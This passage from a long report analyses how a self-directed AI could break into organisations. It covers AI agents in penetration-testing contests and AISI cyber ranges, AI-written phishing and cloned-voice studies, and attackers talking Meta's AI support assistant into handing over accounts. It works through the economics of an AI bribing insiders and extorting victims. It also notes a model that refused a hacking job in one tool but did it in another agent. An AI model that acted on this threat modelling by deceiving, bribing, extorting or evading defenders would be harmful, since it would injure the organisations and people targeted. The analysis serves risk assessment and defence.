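| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 |

The ranking adds the scores for severity and complexity. For severity, a flaw earned from one point (informative) to eight (critical). For complexity, it earned points for how hard it was to detect and, if the entrant exploited it, for how hard it was to exploit. If the entrant confirmed the flaw without exploiting it, a fifth of the exploitation points was subtracted instead of the full amount being added.

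Penetration testers normally prioritize easily exploited flaws, as a sensible attacker would, so a score that rewards complexity is unusual. But the scoring hardly affected how well ARTEMIS did. The mixed version would still have come second on severity alone, and third on the number of valid flaws. The small sample is a bigger problem, because ten people and one counted run of each version are too few to show that the ranking would hold in a repeat. The winner had also done a lot of scouting from outside before receiving the virtual machine.

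The most informative comparison is between agents that used the same model. On Cybench, a set of short hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler agent CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the Stanford network, GPT-5 ranked seventh with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent. The model's hacking knowledge was the same in both cases, so the gap on the Stanford network probably came from how ARTEMIS organised the work.

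### What ARTEMIS cost, and where it went wrong

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 an hour that an average American penetration tester earns. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, but it came seventh, and nearly half its reports were wrong.

The cost per valid flaw is a fairer comparison. Over ten hours at those rates, the mixed version cost about $66 per valid flaw and the GPT-5 version about $30. The professionals found seven valid flaws each on average, so at $60 an hour they would have cost about $87 per flaw, though the researchers actually paid each of them a flat $2,000. The two who found 13 each would have cost $46 per flaw. In 2025, the AI's price advantage over an average professional was therefore at most about threefold, before counting the time spent checking its false alarms.

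ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents, sending one to investigate whenever a scan turned up something interesting. One professional noted a vulnerable directory server but never went back to it, though others reported it. Jones writes that ARTEMIS was also the only entrant still submitting flaws after eight and a half hours.

ARTEMIS made its worst mistakes because it worked through text commands. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a device that had a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, so it looked up known problems with the device online, reported some minor ones and moved on. It also reported that default passwords had worked on a server because it got an "OK" response, when it had only been sent back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have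 noticed. But text commands helped with an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers couldn't open its page. The professionals gave up on it, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

The best professionals were more likely to use a flaw to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look for the next one. This is a weakness in lateral movement, but the task may have encouraged it, because entrants were supposed to find and report flaws. An agent told to take over the network might have behaved differently.

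Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed. It found each at least once, which suggests that it had more trouble recognising a promising lead than exploiting one.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks. More time could have helped both the professionals, who were better at going deeper, and the agent, which didn't get tired. By late 2026, the models in the contest were well behind the strongest ones.

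### The Last Ones

In AISI's ranges, the attacker's only goal is to take over the network, which the Stanford contest mostly didn't test. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, or sections. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the full attack takes 32 steps. AISI planted the weaknesses along the way and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

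In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed the range in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

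If every step were equally hard and every failure final, an agent could go from three completions to six by reducing its failures from about 4% of steps to 2%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

These ranges were easy in some respects, since they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

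### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that nobody deliberately planted a route through it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its design.

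The simulated company keeps its corporate, management and research accounts in three separate Active Directory systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the machines looks for attacks. Each model starts on a machine connected to the network, with no login to the company's Windows systems. It has to gain control of the research systems and prove it by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

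GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, took over the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network, but not that it always does. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

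Sol's failure is surprising because it had the best result on the earlier range, The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. Following a route that someone has planted may be very different from finding one in a network designed to have none. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions, so the gap between Sol and Astra may be smaller than it appears from their scores.

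In AISI's ranges, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned on different systems. If a tool didn't work or didn't exist, they repaired or built one. Their work involved cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. An attacker needs to work this way when every known technique has failed, and it is close to the research that Astra did in OpenAI's exploit tests.

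The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### What $168 buys from a person

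At $60 an hour, $168 pays for 2.8 hours of a professional tester's time. GPT-6 Astra's $429 pays for just over seven.

AISI does not appear to have published how long Zero Energy would take a person. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work that some news coverage compared with the model's five hours was the time AISI spent designing, building and securing the range.

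The Last Ones offers a rough comparison. It would take a person an estimated 20 hours, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour, and its network was weaker than Zero Energy's and had a planted route. If Zero Energy takes a person at least as long, GPT-6.2 Astra cost at most a seventh as much. A person would be cheaper only if they took over the research systems in under 2.8 hours, on a network that specialists had designed to prevent it. That is very unlikely, so the AI almost certainly costs less here, though nobody has measured by how much.

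The $60 is also a salary, and a company that hires out testers charges more to cover its other costs. But the $168 covers only the use of the model, not the work of setting up the agent.

The AI's advantage in speed is less certain, because a very good tester might need fewer than 15.4 working hours. But the model can work through the night, and anyone who can pay for 12 copies can attack 12 networks at once.

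In another project, AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in a real computing system. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by chaining five steps. The work cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the weakness. This is some evidence that the low cost isn't limited to simulated networks.

An AI that bought an ordinary account from an access broker for $700, the typical price in Verizon's data, and then spent $168 gaining administrator access would pay about a third less than the $1,300 typical of an administrator account. These figures come from very different networks, so the saving is only illustrative. But if moving through a network becomes cheap, any way into it becomes more valuable, including a password that someone gave away over the phone, so technical skill could make deception more worthwhile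 for an AI.

### What the range left out

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Someone using the public versions would probably have had much more trouble. But safeguards can fail. In the Stanford contest, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the job in Anthropic's coding tool but did it in ARTEMIS, and the researchers say they used no special tricks. Safeguards that refuse requests also wouldn't apply to a self-directed AI, since nobody would be asking it to hack.

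A mistake in the range's set-up matters more. A router error let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services and the domain controllers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says the models in effect started with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of how well models move through a network, but poor evidence of whether they can get into one. The mistake alone presumably didn't make the range easy, since Sol didn't solve it.

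Some common protections were also missing. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because it didn't work well in the simulation. This may have made the test easier, since attackers often move between machines by stealing such secrets. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. This is more realistic than it sounds, because real organisations are slow to fix even flaws that attackers are known to use.

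The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so there was nobody to deceive. A larger network would offer more ways in but also more places to get lost, so it's hard to say whether it would be easier for an AI.

The most serious limitation is that the network had only automatic security software, with no person or AI to investigate its warnings or throw the attacker out. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes how a good security team at one organisation cut off, within 20 minutes, all three machines that CISA's testers had broken into, forcing the testers to abandon their route. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about 16 times that long.

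Against such a team, an agent would have to avoid being noticed, and the evidence that models are getting better at this is weak. Irregular also tested separate hacking skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of its network attack tasks, compared with 94% for Sol, but on evasion tasks Astra succeeded in 52% and Sol in 51%. If stealth isn't improving along with the other skills, defenders who watch their networks closely may still stop models that can solve Zero Energy.

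But many organisations don't watch that closely. The federal organisation that CISA tested missed its attackers for the whole first phase. Even at the organisation with the fast team, the testers still found routes through its logins and cloud settings when they resumed from an assumed foothold.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better agent software or a human guide could improve them. That is a reasonable description of what the models can do in the range, but they could do worse on a network with active defenders.

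### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC wrote that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", and its main advice was to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

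This was stronger language than the agency had used shortly before. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, predicted that AI would let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but would probably not change their goals. A week before the Zero Energy results, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

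Both assessments can be right because they concern different models. The attackers in the November warning mostly used ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, while AISI tested two of the strongest models with their safeguards off. Weaker attackers may catch up soon. The Decoder reports that on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the best freely downloadable models performed as well as the leading closed models of four to five months earlier. They were further behind on the cyber ranges, so it may take longer for weaker attackers to be able to solve something like Zero Energy.

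The advice to expose fewer systems is sensible, but the Zero Energy result supports it only indirectly. The test showed how cheaply a model can take over a network from the inside when nobody responds, which makes it more important to keep attackers out and to quickly notice those who get in. Because of the router mistake, it showed little about how well outer defences stop these models. AISI plans to test breaking in and taking over separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

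## Phishing and impersonation

The models in AISI's Zero Energy test started with access to a machine on the network. Real attackers have to get that access themselves, often by deceiving someone. People were good at this long before language models. AI has made deception far cheaper, but it is less clear that AI is more convincing than a skilled human.

### The human methods

In mass phishing, the attacker sends the same message to thousands of people, for example a warning that their password is about to expire, with a link to a copy of the real login page. Few recipients fall for it, but each message costs almost nothing to send. Spear phishing takes more work because the attacker finds out what the recipient does and whom they work with, then writes a message that fits.

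Other attackers phone the help desk, whose staff reset passwords for employees who have lost access, often without knowing the caller. The attacker gives a real employee's name, answers the security questions with details from social media or old leaks, and asks for a reset. If this works, the attacker has a valid login without contacting the employee.

Some attackers get hired for remote work under an invented or stolen identity. The employer then creates an account for them, as happened with the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases. Getting hired takes weeks, but their access looks legitimate for as long as the job lasts.

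### Marks & Spencer, April 2025

The break-in at the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) shows what people can achieve by deception. According to Claims Journal (2025), M&S chairman Archie Norman told members of parliament in July 2025 that the hackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation" of one of the company's third-party users. They entered on April 17, and M&S detected them two days later. King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact* says the attackers seem to have persuaded a contractor's support desk to reset the password of an administrator-level account. This commentary comes from outside the company, but it fits Norman's account.

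M&S took no online orders for more than six weeks and estimated its lost profits at about £300 million, up to half of which it hoped to recover (TheIndustry.fashion, *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear*, 2025).

Norman believed that a ransomware operation called DragonForce had instigated the attack through an intermediary. Krebs on Security's *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (2025) reports that police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on M&S and two other retailers. Investigators have linked these attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose English-speaking group that often poses as employees or contractors to deceive help desks. According to Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026), American prosecutors allege that the group's members carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022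 and September 2025 and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms, an average of nearly $1 million per intrusion.

An AI would have little room to improve on this against a single well-chosen company, but it could approach far more people. The Grocer reports that Norman told the committee the attacker "only has to be lucky once" among 50,000 people. If a trick worked on one person in 10,000, an attacker who tried it on all 50,000 would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. An AI could phone that many people, which no human caller could do, although the company would probably notice before it finished.

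### Do AI-written emails work better?

Attackers already use language models to research their targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers ask models for the internal hierarchies of finance, security and personnel departments, and for the outside firms that large companies deal with. One attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a target's computer. With this information, an attacker can write plausible messages to the people who have administrator rights or handle sensitive data.

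*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of AI-written spear phishing emails. The 101 participants, recruited mostly through universities, expected targeted marketing emails. An automated tool searched the web to build a profile of each person, then used a language model to write a tailored email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Of the people sent AI emails, 54% clicked on a link, the same share as for an email written by human experts.

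This is weaker evidence of equal skill than it sounds, because the experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a separate email to each person. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the trial could not reliably detect even a 25-percentage-point advantage for either side. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the journal version, reports the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

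*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026), a much larger trial, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Small models running on a single graphics processor searched for public information about each employee and wrote tailored emails. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

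| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a model | – | 3.7% |
| Tailored, by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored, by a model with human corrections | 56% | – |
| Tailored, by people | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24.2% |

In the larger trial, the human was clearly better. Only 99 of the handwritten emails arrived, but they drew 24 clicks, too many to attribute to luck if the true rate was 10%. The models were far weaker than the best available, and ChatGPT produced better profiles when the researchers tried it on a few volunteers. The trial therefore shows what a low-budget, secretive attacker can do, but not how a leading model of late 2026 would compare with the same researcher.

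Czybik and colleagues write that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison is partly between different groups of people. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online. Among employees with such information, about 7% clicked on the model's generic email and about 5% on the human-written one. Tailoring by the models therefore probably raised clicks by a factor of one and a half to two.

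More information about a target didn't help the models. Employees with the most public information about them clicked on about 6% of the tailored emails, compared with about 12% for the others. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and lose the specific details that make an email convincing. These employees may also have been more careful.

Other trials suggest that models can at least match people. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as those written by communications professionals. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they seemed, but this study measured people's opinions of the emails rather than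 whether they clicked.

The story in a phishing email can matter more than who wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers sent eight versions of a phishing email to 7,225 students. A threat to their course registration got 37.3% of recipients to click, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions. An AI that can cheaply send many versions and see which ones work could become more persuasive by finding such a story through trial and error, even if it had no special insight into people.

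### From a click to a break-in

All these percentages are click rates, and a click alone rarely gives an attacker access. The victim usually still has to type in a password or run a file. The attacker then has to get past any second login check and find something valuable that the account can reach, all before anyone notices.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click earns the attacker money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which have a median of 2.35%. If that rate is right, a 54% click rate means that about 1.3% of recipients become paying victims. Their low and high assumptions give 0.3% and 4.3%. The true figure could lie outside this range, because giving a stranger a password is quite different from making an ordinary purchase.

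A successful call to a help desk skips most of these steps because the reset gives the attacker a working login. A call can therefore be much more useful to an attacker than a click on a phishing link, so it matters how well AI can hold a phone conversation.

### Cloned voices and faces

Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, had 4,100 American adults listen to a recording or read a transcript of a scam call. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The highest rate was 36.1%, for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress, according to the summary *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%, so an emotional story also worked well without AI.

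Some AI voices were about as persuasive as human ones. Participants recognised AI callers fairly often, but they also mistook most human callers for AI, which suggests they were generally suspicious more than able to tell the two apart. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion.

The participants were judging someone else's call, and the 16.5% includes those who weren't sure. A help-desk employee would ask questions, follow a procedure and perhaps put the caller on hold. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI could have made the call that seems to have let the attackers into M&S. Fluent English has presumably been an advantage for Scattered Spider, but an attacker with a voice model no longer needs to speak it.

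There is less evidence on faked video. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Video calls with victims were rare. Some operators used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice) in these calls, while others briefly brought in a real person. A recorded fake is easier to make than a live one because its maker can discard the bad attempts.

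Of the common kinds of impersonation, posing as a job applicant depends most on having a face to show. A language model can write an application and answer interview questions, but many employers also want to see the applicant, check an identity document and send a laptop to a real address. A self-directed AI would probably need a person's help with some of these steps. It would find it especially hard to fool a company that interviews finalists in person.

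### Long conversations

Some deceptions depend on trust built over weeks. A false recruiter, for example, might chat with an engineer for a month before sending a malicious file. Similarly, in romance-baiting scams, workers befriend victims online, and managers then push the victims into fake investments. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the about 300 staff at one operation did the early contact and trust-building, mostly from scripts. A language model could take over much of this work.

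They also ran an experiment in which 22 participants chatted for a week with a human and with an AI agent that posed as human and imitated human texting habits. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% (ten people) did what it asked, compared with 18% (four people) for the human. With so few participants, the gap could easily be much smaller in a larger trial, but the result suggests that an AI can keep up a human identity for days.

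The strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade experts comes from politics and fundraising. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). AI systems shifted people's opinions on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

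This advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI posing as a colleague faces much the same limits, because a colleague who instantly sends 300 words would look odd. On the phone, it can't speak much faster than a person. Impersonation may therefore remove most of this advantage.

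In his post *Hacking humans*, Armstrong (2017) distinguishes between getting a person to do one specific thing, changing what the person values, and taking over the person's will entirely. A break-in usually requires only one specific action, such as a password reset, and human attackers already get people to do this. A superhuman persuader would gain little with targets who already comply, but more with those who have learned to refuse.

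### What cheap messages change

Suppose a tailored message costs $15 when a person researches and writes it and 5 cents when a model does, and that 5% of either kind succeed. These figures are only illustrative. The attacker breaks even when a victim is worth the cost of a message divided by its chance of success:

- By hand, $15 ÷ 0.05 = $300.
- By model, $0.05 ÷ 0.05 = $1.

It is now profitable to send a tailored message to anyone worth between $1 and $300 to the attacker, even though the messages are no more persuasive. If the model's messages were only half as persuasive, the break-even value would still be $2.

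Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write to each target by hand, which costs about $20 at the American wage they use. Their automated emails cost about 4 cents each. In the German trial, each email took a person seven minutes, which would cost about $4 at the same wage, or $17 per click at a 24.2% click rate. The models' emails were clicked less than half as often but cost only about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click, which is less than a fiftieth of the person's cost per click.

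But this leaves out the work after a successful message. If turning each success into money takes another $100 of a person's time, the break-even values become $400 and $101, and the AI's advantage shrinks from 300-fold to about fourfold. A self-directed AI could do the later work too, but if each success required an attack as expensive as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, $168, a victim would have to be worth about $169 for the attack to break even. Cheap messages matter most for simple frauds, in which little work remains after the victim complies.

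Heiding and colleagues also estimated the cost of building the system at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or about $16,000. They calculated that it would pay for itself after 2,859 to 54,123 targets, depending on how often clicks lead to money. An AI that can write its own tools would presumably need fewer targets to break even.

Automated scam calls to ordinary consumers are barely profitable. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* estimates that human callers lose $27 an hour at American wages, while the profitable AI voices earn $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, the system would have to call continuously for 226 to 655 days to repay its development cost. Small changes in the price of AI or the success rate could therefore have a large effect on profits.

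Saving on labour hardly matters for the most valuable victims, because an attacker who makes $1 million from an intrusion can afford a skilled human caller. An AI would need some other advantage, such as making hundreds of calls at once. A self-directed AI would also not be deterred by the threat of prison, which probably keeps many capable people from trying such attacks. *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026) reports the sentencing of a man tied to Scattered Spider for his part in a phishing campaign.

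### Defences that work even when the victim is fooled

Defenders would have to cut the success rate of a 5-cent message from 5% to one in 6,000 to raise its break-even value back to $300. Training employees to be more suspicious is unlikely to achieve that, but some other defences can, because they work even if the victim believes the story.

Passkeys and hardware security keys replace the password with a secret stored on a device, which uses it only to log in at the genuine website's address. Even if a persuasive email leads an employee to a perfect copy of the login page, the employee has no password to type, and the device sends the copy nothing that would work on the real site.

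This protection fails if the help desk will register a new key for anyone who sounds convincing, so an organisation has to make its recovery process as strict as its login. It also fails if the employee logs in properly and then authorises a malicious application. Callers persuaded people to do this in the 2025 campaign that Mandiant tracked.

A call-back check, in which the employee hangs up and phones the number in the company's own records, helps with recovery. A cloned voice is then useless unless the attacker also controls that number or has changed the record. The check also fails if an employee skips it because the caller seems to be an impatient executive, so the rule has to apply to executives too.

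Companies can require two people to approve a payment. If an attacker has a 5% chance of fooling each of them independently, the chance of fooling both is 0.25%, and the break-even value rises from $1 to $20. In practice the gain is smaller, because the second person may approve whatever the first approved. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker from stealing a login.

Filters are less dependable. In the German trial, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. AI may do better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails that Heiding and colleagues gave it and none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that it would rarely flag legitimate mail. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten would be unacceptable in an office, yet it would still have about a 15% chance of getting all 18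 right.

Some deceptions will still succeed. BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the German trial, recommends that organisations plan for attackers to take over some accounts, for example by limiting what each account can reach. After Zero Energy, this advice looks harder to carry out, because GPT-6.2 Astra took over a network that specialists had divided and protected in this way.

### Talking an AI support agent into it

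Companies are also replacing help-desk staff with AI, which gives attackers a new target. In March 2026, Meta gave all Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could reset passwords. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account during a password reset, so an attacker could supply their own and take over the account.

Attackers took over 20,225 Instagram accounts between April 17 and May 31, according to All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password*. The accounts included the Obama White House's and one belonging to a senior member of the US Space Force. Some users told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human employee (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*). Meta said it had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, according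 to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

The attack was both social engineering and technical hacking. The attackers got in by asking, much as they would with a human help desk, but the request worked because Meta had let the software change an account's email address without proper proof of ownership. A company can fix such a flaw for every conversation at once, which it can't do with human staff. Until then, the same request may work thousands of times. Techlicious writes that any form of second login check would have stopped the attack, while All About Cookies says more cautiously that this step would have stopped most of the takeovers.

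The trick was simple enough to spread through Telegram groups, so people didn't need AI to use it. An AI attacker would have more of an advantage in finding new tricks like it. It could try thousands of different requests, and a support agent with no memory of earlier conversations would have no way to connect them. To detect and slow the attempts, the company would have to compare conversations across accounts and limit how often anyone can try.

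## Bribery, extortion and recruited insiders

Employees may sell access to their employer's systems or give it up under threat. Training them to recognise impersonators does little to prevent bribery, because someone who takes a bribe usually knows what they are doing. Bribery was rare in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, but one bribed employee can do a lot of damage. An employee who deals with a briber only through a chat app can't tell whether the briber is a person or an AI.

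Bribery and extortion follow similar steps. The attacker finds a person with access, or a victim with something to lose, and looks for a motive or secret to exploit. The attacker then contacts that person, makes a credible offer or threat, pays any bribe, and collects what was agreed or demanded.

### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed a small group of its overseas customer-support agents with cash to copy customers' data (The Hacker News, 2025).

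Some of the agents worked in India for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that TaskUs workers there earned $500 to $700 a month. The data helped the criminals pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency, though it didn't let them into Coinbase's vaults. A person who claimed to be one of the hackers said that his team handled the bribes and, for a share of the proceeds, passed the data to groups that specialised in deceiving customers. Two security researchers found him credible.

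The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated its total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

A lawsuit against TaskUs alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each photo of a customer's account, and that one employee sometimes took 200 photos a day (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). It also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that even team leaders took part. TaskUs laid off 226 people at the site but says it found only two who had stolen data. If the allegations are true, the criminals needed to win over only one or two people, who then recruited the others in person.

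### A ransomware gang's offer to a reporter

In July 2025 Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, received a message on the encrypted chat app Signal offering him 15% of any ransom if he gave the sender access to his work computer. He consulted an editor and then played along, an exchange he describes in *'You'll never need to work again'*.

The sender claimed to recruit insiders for Medusa, a ransomware operation that rents its platform to other criminals. He raised the offer to 25% and estimated that the gang could demand tens of millions. When Tidy asked for proof, the sender gave him the address of Medusa's dark web site and offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, about $55,000. He also wanted Tidy to run some code on his work laptop and report the result.

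Tidy stalled, and after three days the gang lost patience. It flooded his phone with requests to approve a login to his BBC account, a technique that works if the victim accepts one by mistake or to stop the requests. The BBC cut him off from all its systems as a precaution. The gang apologised, said the deal was still open, and disappeared a few days later.

The gang failed at the first step, finding a person with access. It apparently assumed that Tidy was technically minded and had high-level access to BBC systems, but he didn't have that access. An AI would probably have avoided this mistake, since a quick search shows his job. It also wouldn't have run out of patience after three days, although the gang's impatience may have been a tactic.

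The security firm NCC Group writes that ransomware gangs increasingly recruit insiders, and that they often target employees in IT and technical roles because one such employee's account can give access to many systems.

### When an insider accepts

As a simple approximation, an insider accepts a bribe when

bribe > (chance of being caught × loss if caught) + reluctance.

Reluctance is the money it would take to overcome the person's loyalty and conscience if there were no risk at all.

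A support agent who earns $600 a month and thinks there is a 50% chance of being caught and losing ten years' wages ($72,000) faces an expected loss of $36,000. At $200 a photo, 180 photos would cover that loss, fewer than the lawsuit alleges were taken on the busiest days. For an engineer earning $12,000 a month, the same assumptions give an expected loss of $720,000. Bribery is therefore cheapest where people with low wages can see valuable data. A company can make bribes more expensive by paying these people more, watching them more closely or limiting how many records each can open. Coinbase's reward probably helps too, because anyone who knows about a bribe can now earn money by reporting it.

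The formula holds only if the briber pays. Insiders can't sue a criminal who doesn't, so they have to discount the offer by the chance of being cheated. If the BBC had paid a $20 million ransom, Tidy's 25% would have been $5 million. But if he had seen only a 1% chance of receiving it, the offer would have been worth $50,000 to him, slightly less than the deposit. The gang presumably offered the deposit because of this risk.

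A self-directed AI starts without money or a reputation among criminals. The Coinbase case suggests that bribery can be expensive, since paying $200 per customer for data on 69,000 people would have cost about $13.8 million. The actual total may have been much lower, but an AI would still need money upfront or an insider willing to wait for a share. It could steal the money first, and it could hold and send cryptocurrency without a bank account.

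An AI also has an advantage over a human briber because the police can't arrest it if the insider reports the bribe, although they could seize the computers it runs on if they found them.

### When a victim pays

In extortion, the attacker threatens harm and offers to refrain from it in return for money. A victim who thinks only about money should pay at most

harm × (chance of harm without payment − chance of harm with payment).

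Suppose a company would lose $1 million if its stolen files were published. It thinks there is a 60% chance of publication if it refuses to pay and a 20% chance if it pays. Paying lowers the chance by 40 percentage points, so the company should pay at most $400,000. If it trusts an unknown AI less and thinks paying would lower the chance only to 50%, it should pay at most $100,000.

A gang with many victims has some reason to keep its promises, because future victims won't pay if it is known to publish stolen files even after being paid. An unknown attacker has no record of keeping promises, so victims have less reason to trust it. But this handicap applies to any newcomer, and an AI doesn't have to reveal that it is an AI. It could build a reputation under an invented name, as human gangs do, or join an operation like Medusa and use that name.

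An AI's threats might also be more believable, because it would lose almost nothing by carrying them out and could set the files to be published automatically. If the company thought publication was 90% likely without payment and 50% likely with it, the ceiling on the payment would be back at $400,000.

Coinbase's refusal shows that an extortionist has to be able to offer a real reduction in harm. At the low estimate of $180 million in costs, paying $20 million would have been worthwhile if it had lowered the chance of that harm by more than 11 percentage points. But the criminals had already used the data to deceive customers, and had apparently shared it with other groups. Paying one group couldn't undo this, so the reduction may have been close to zero. Companies also have reasons to refuse that the formula leaves out, such as not wanting to encourage the next attacker.

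### Data extortion with Claude

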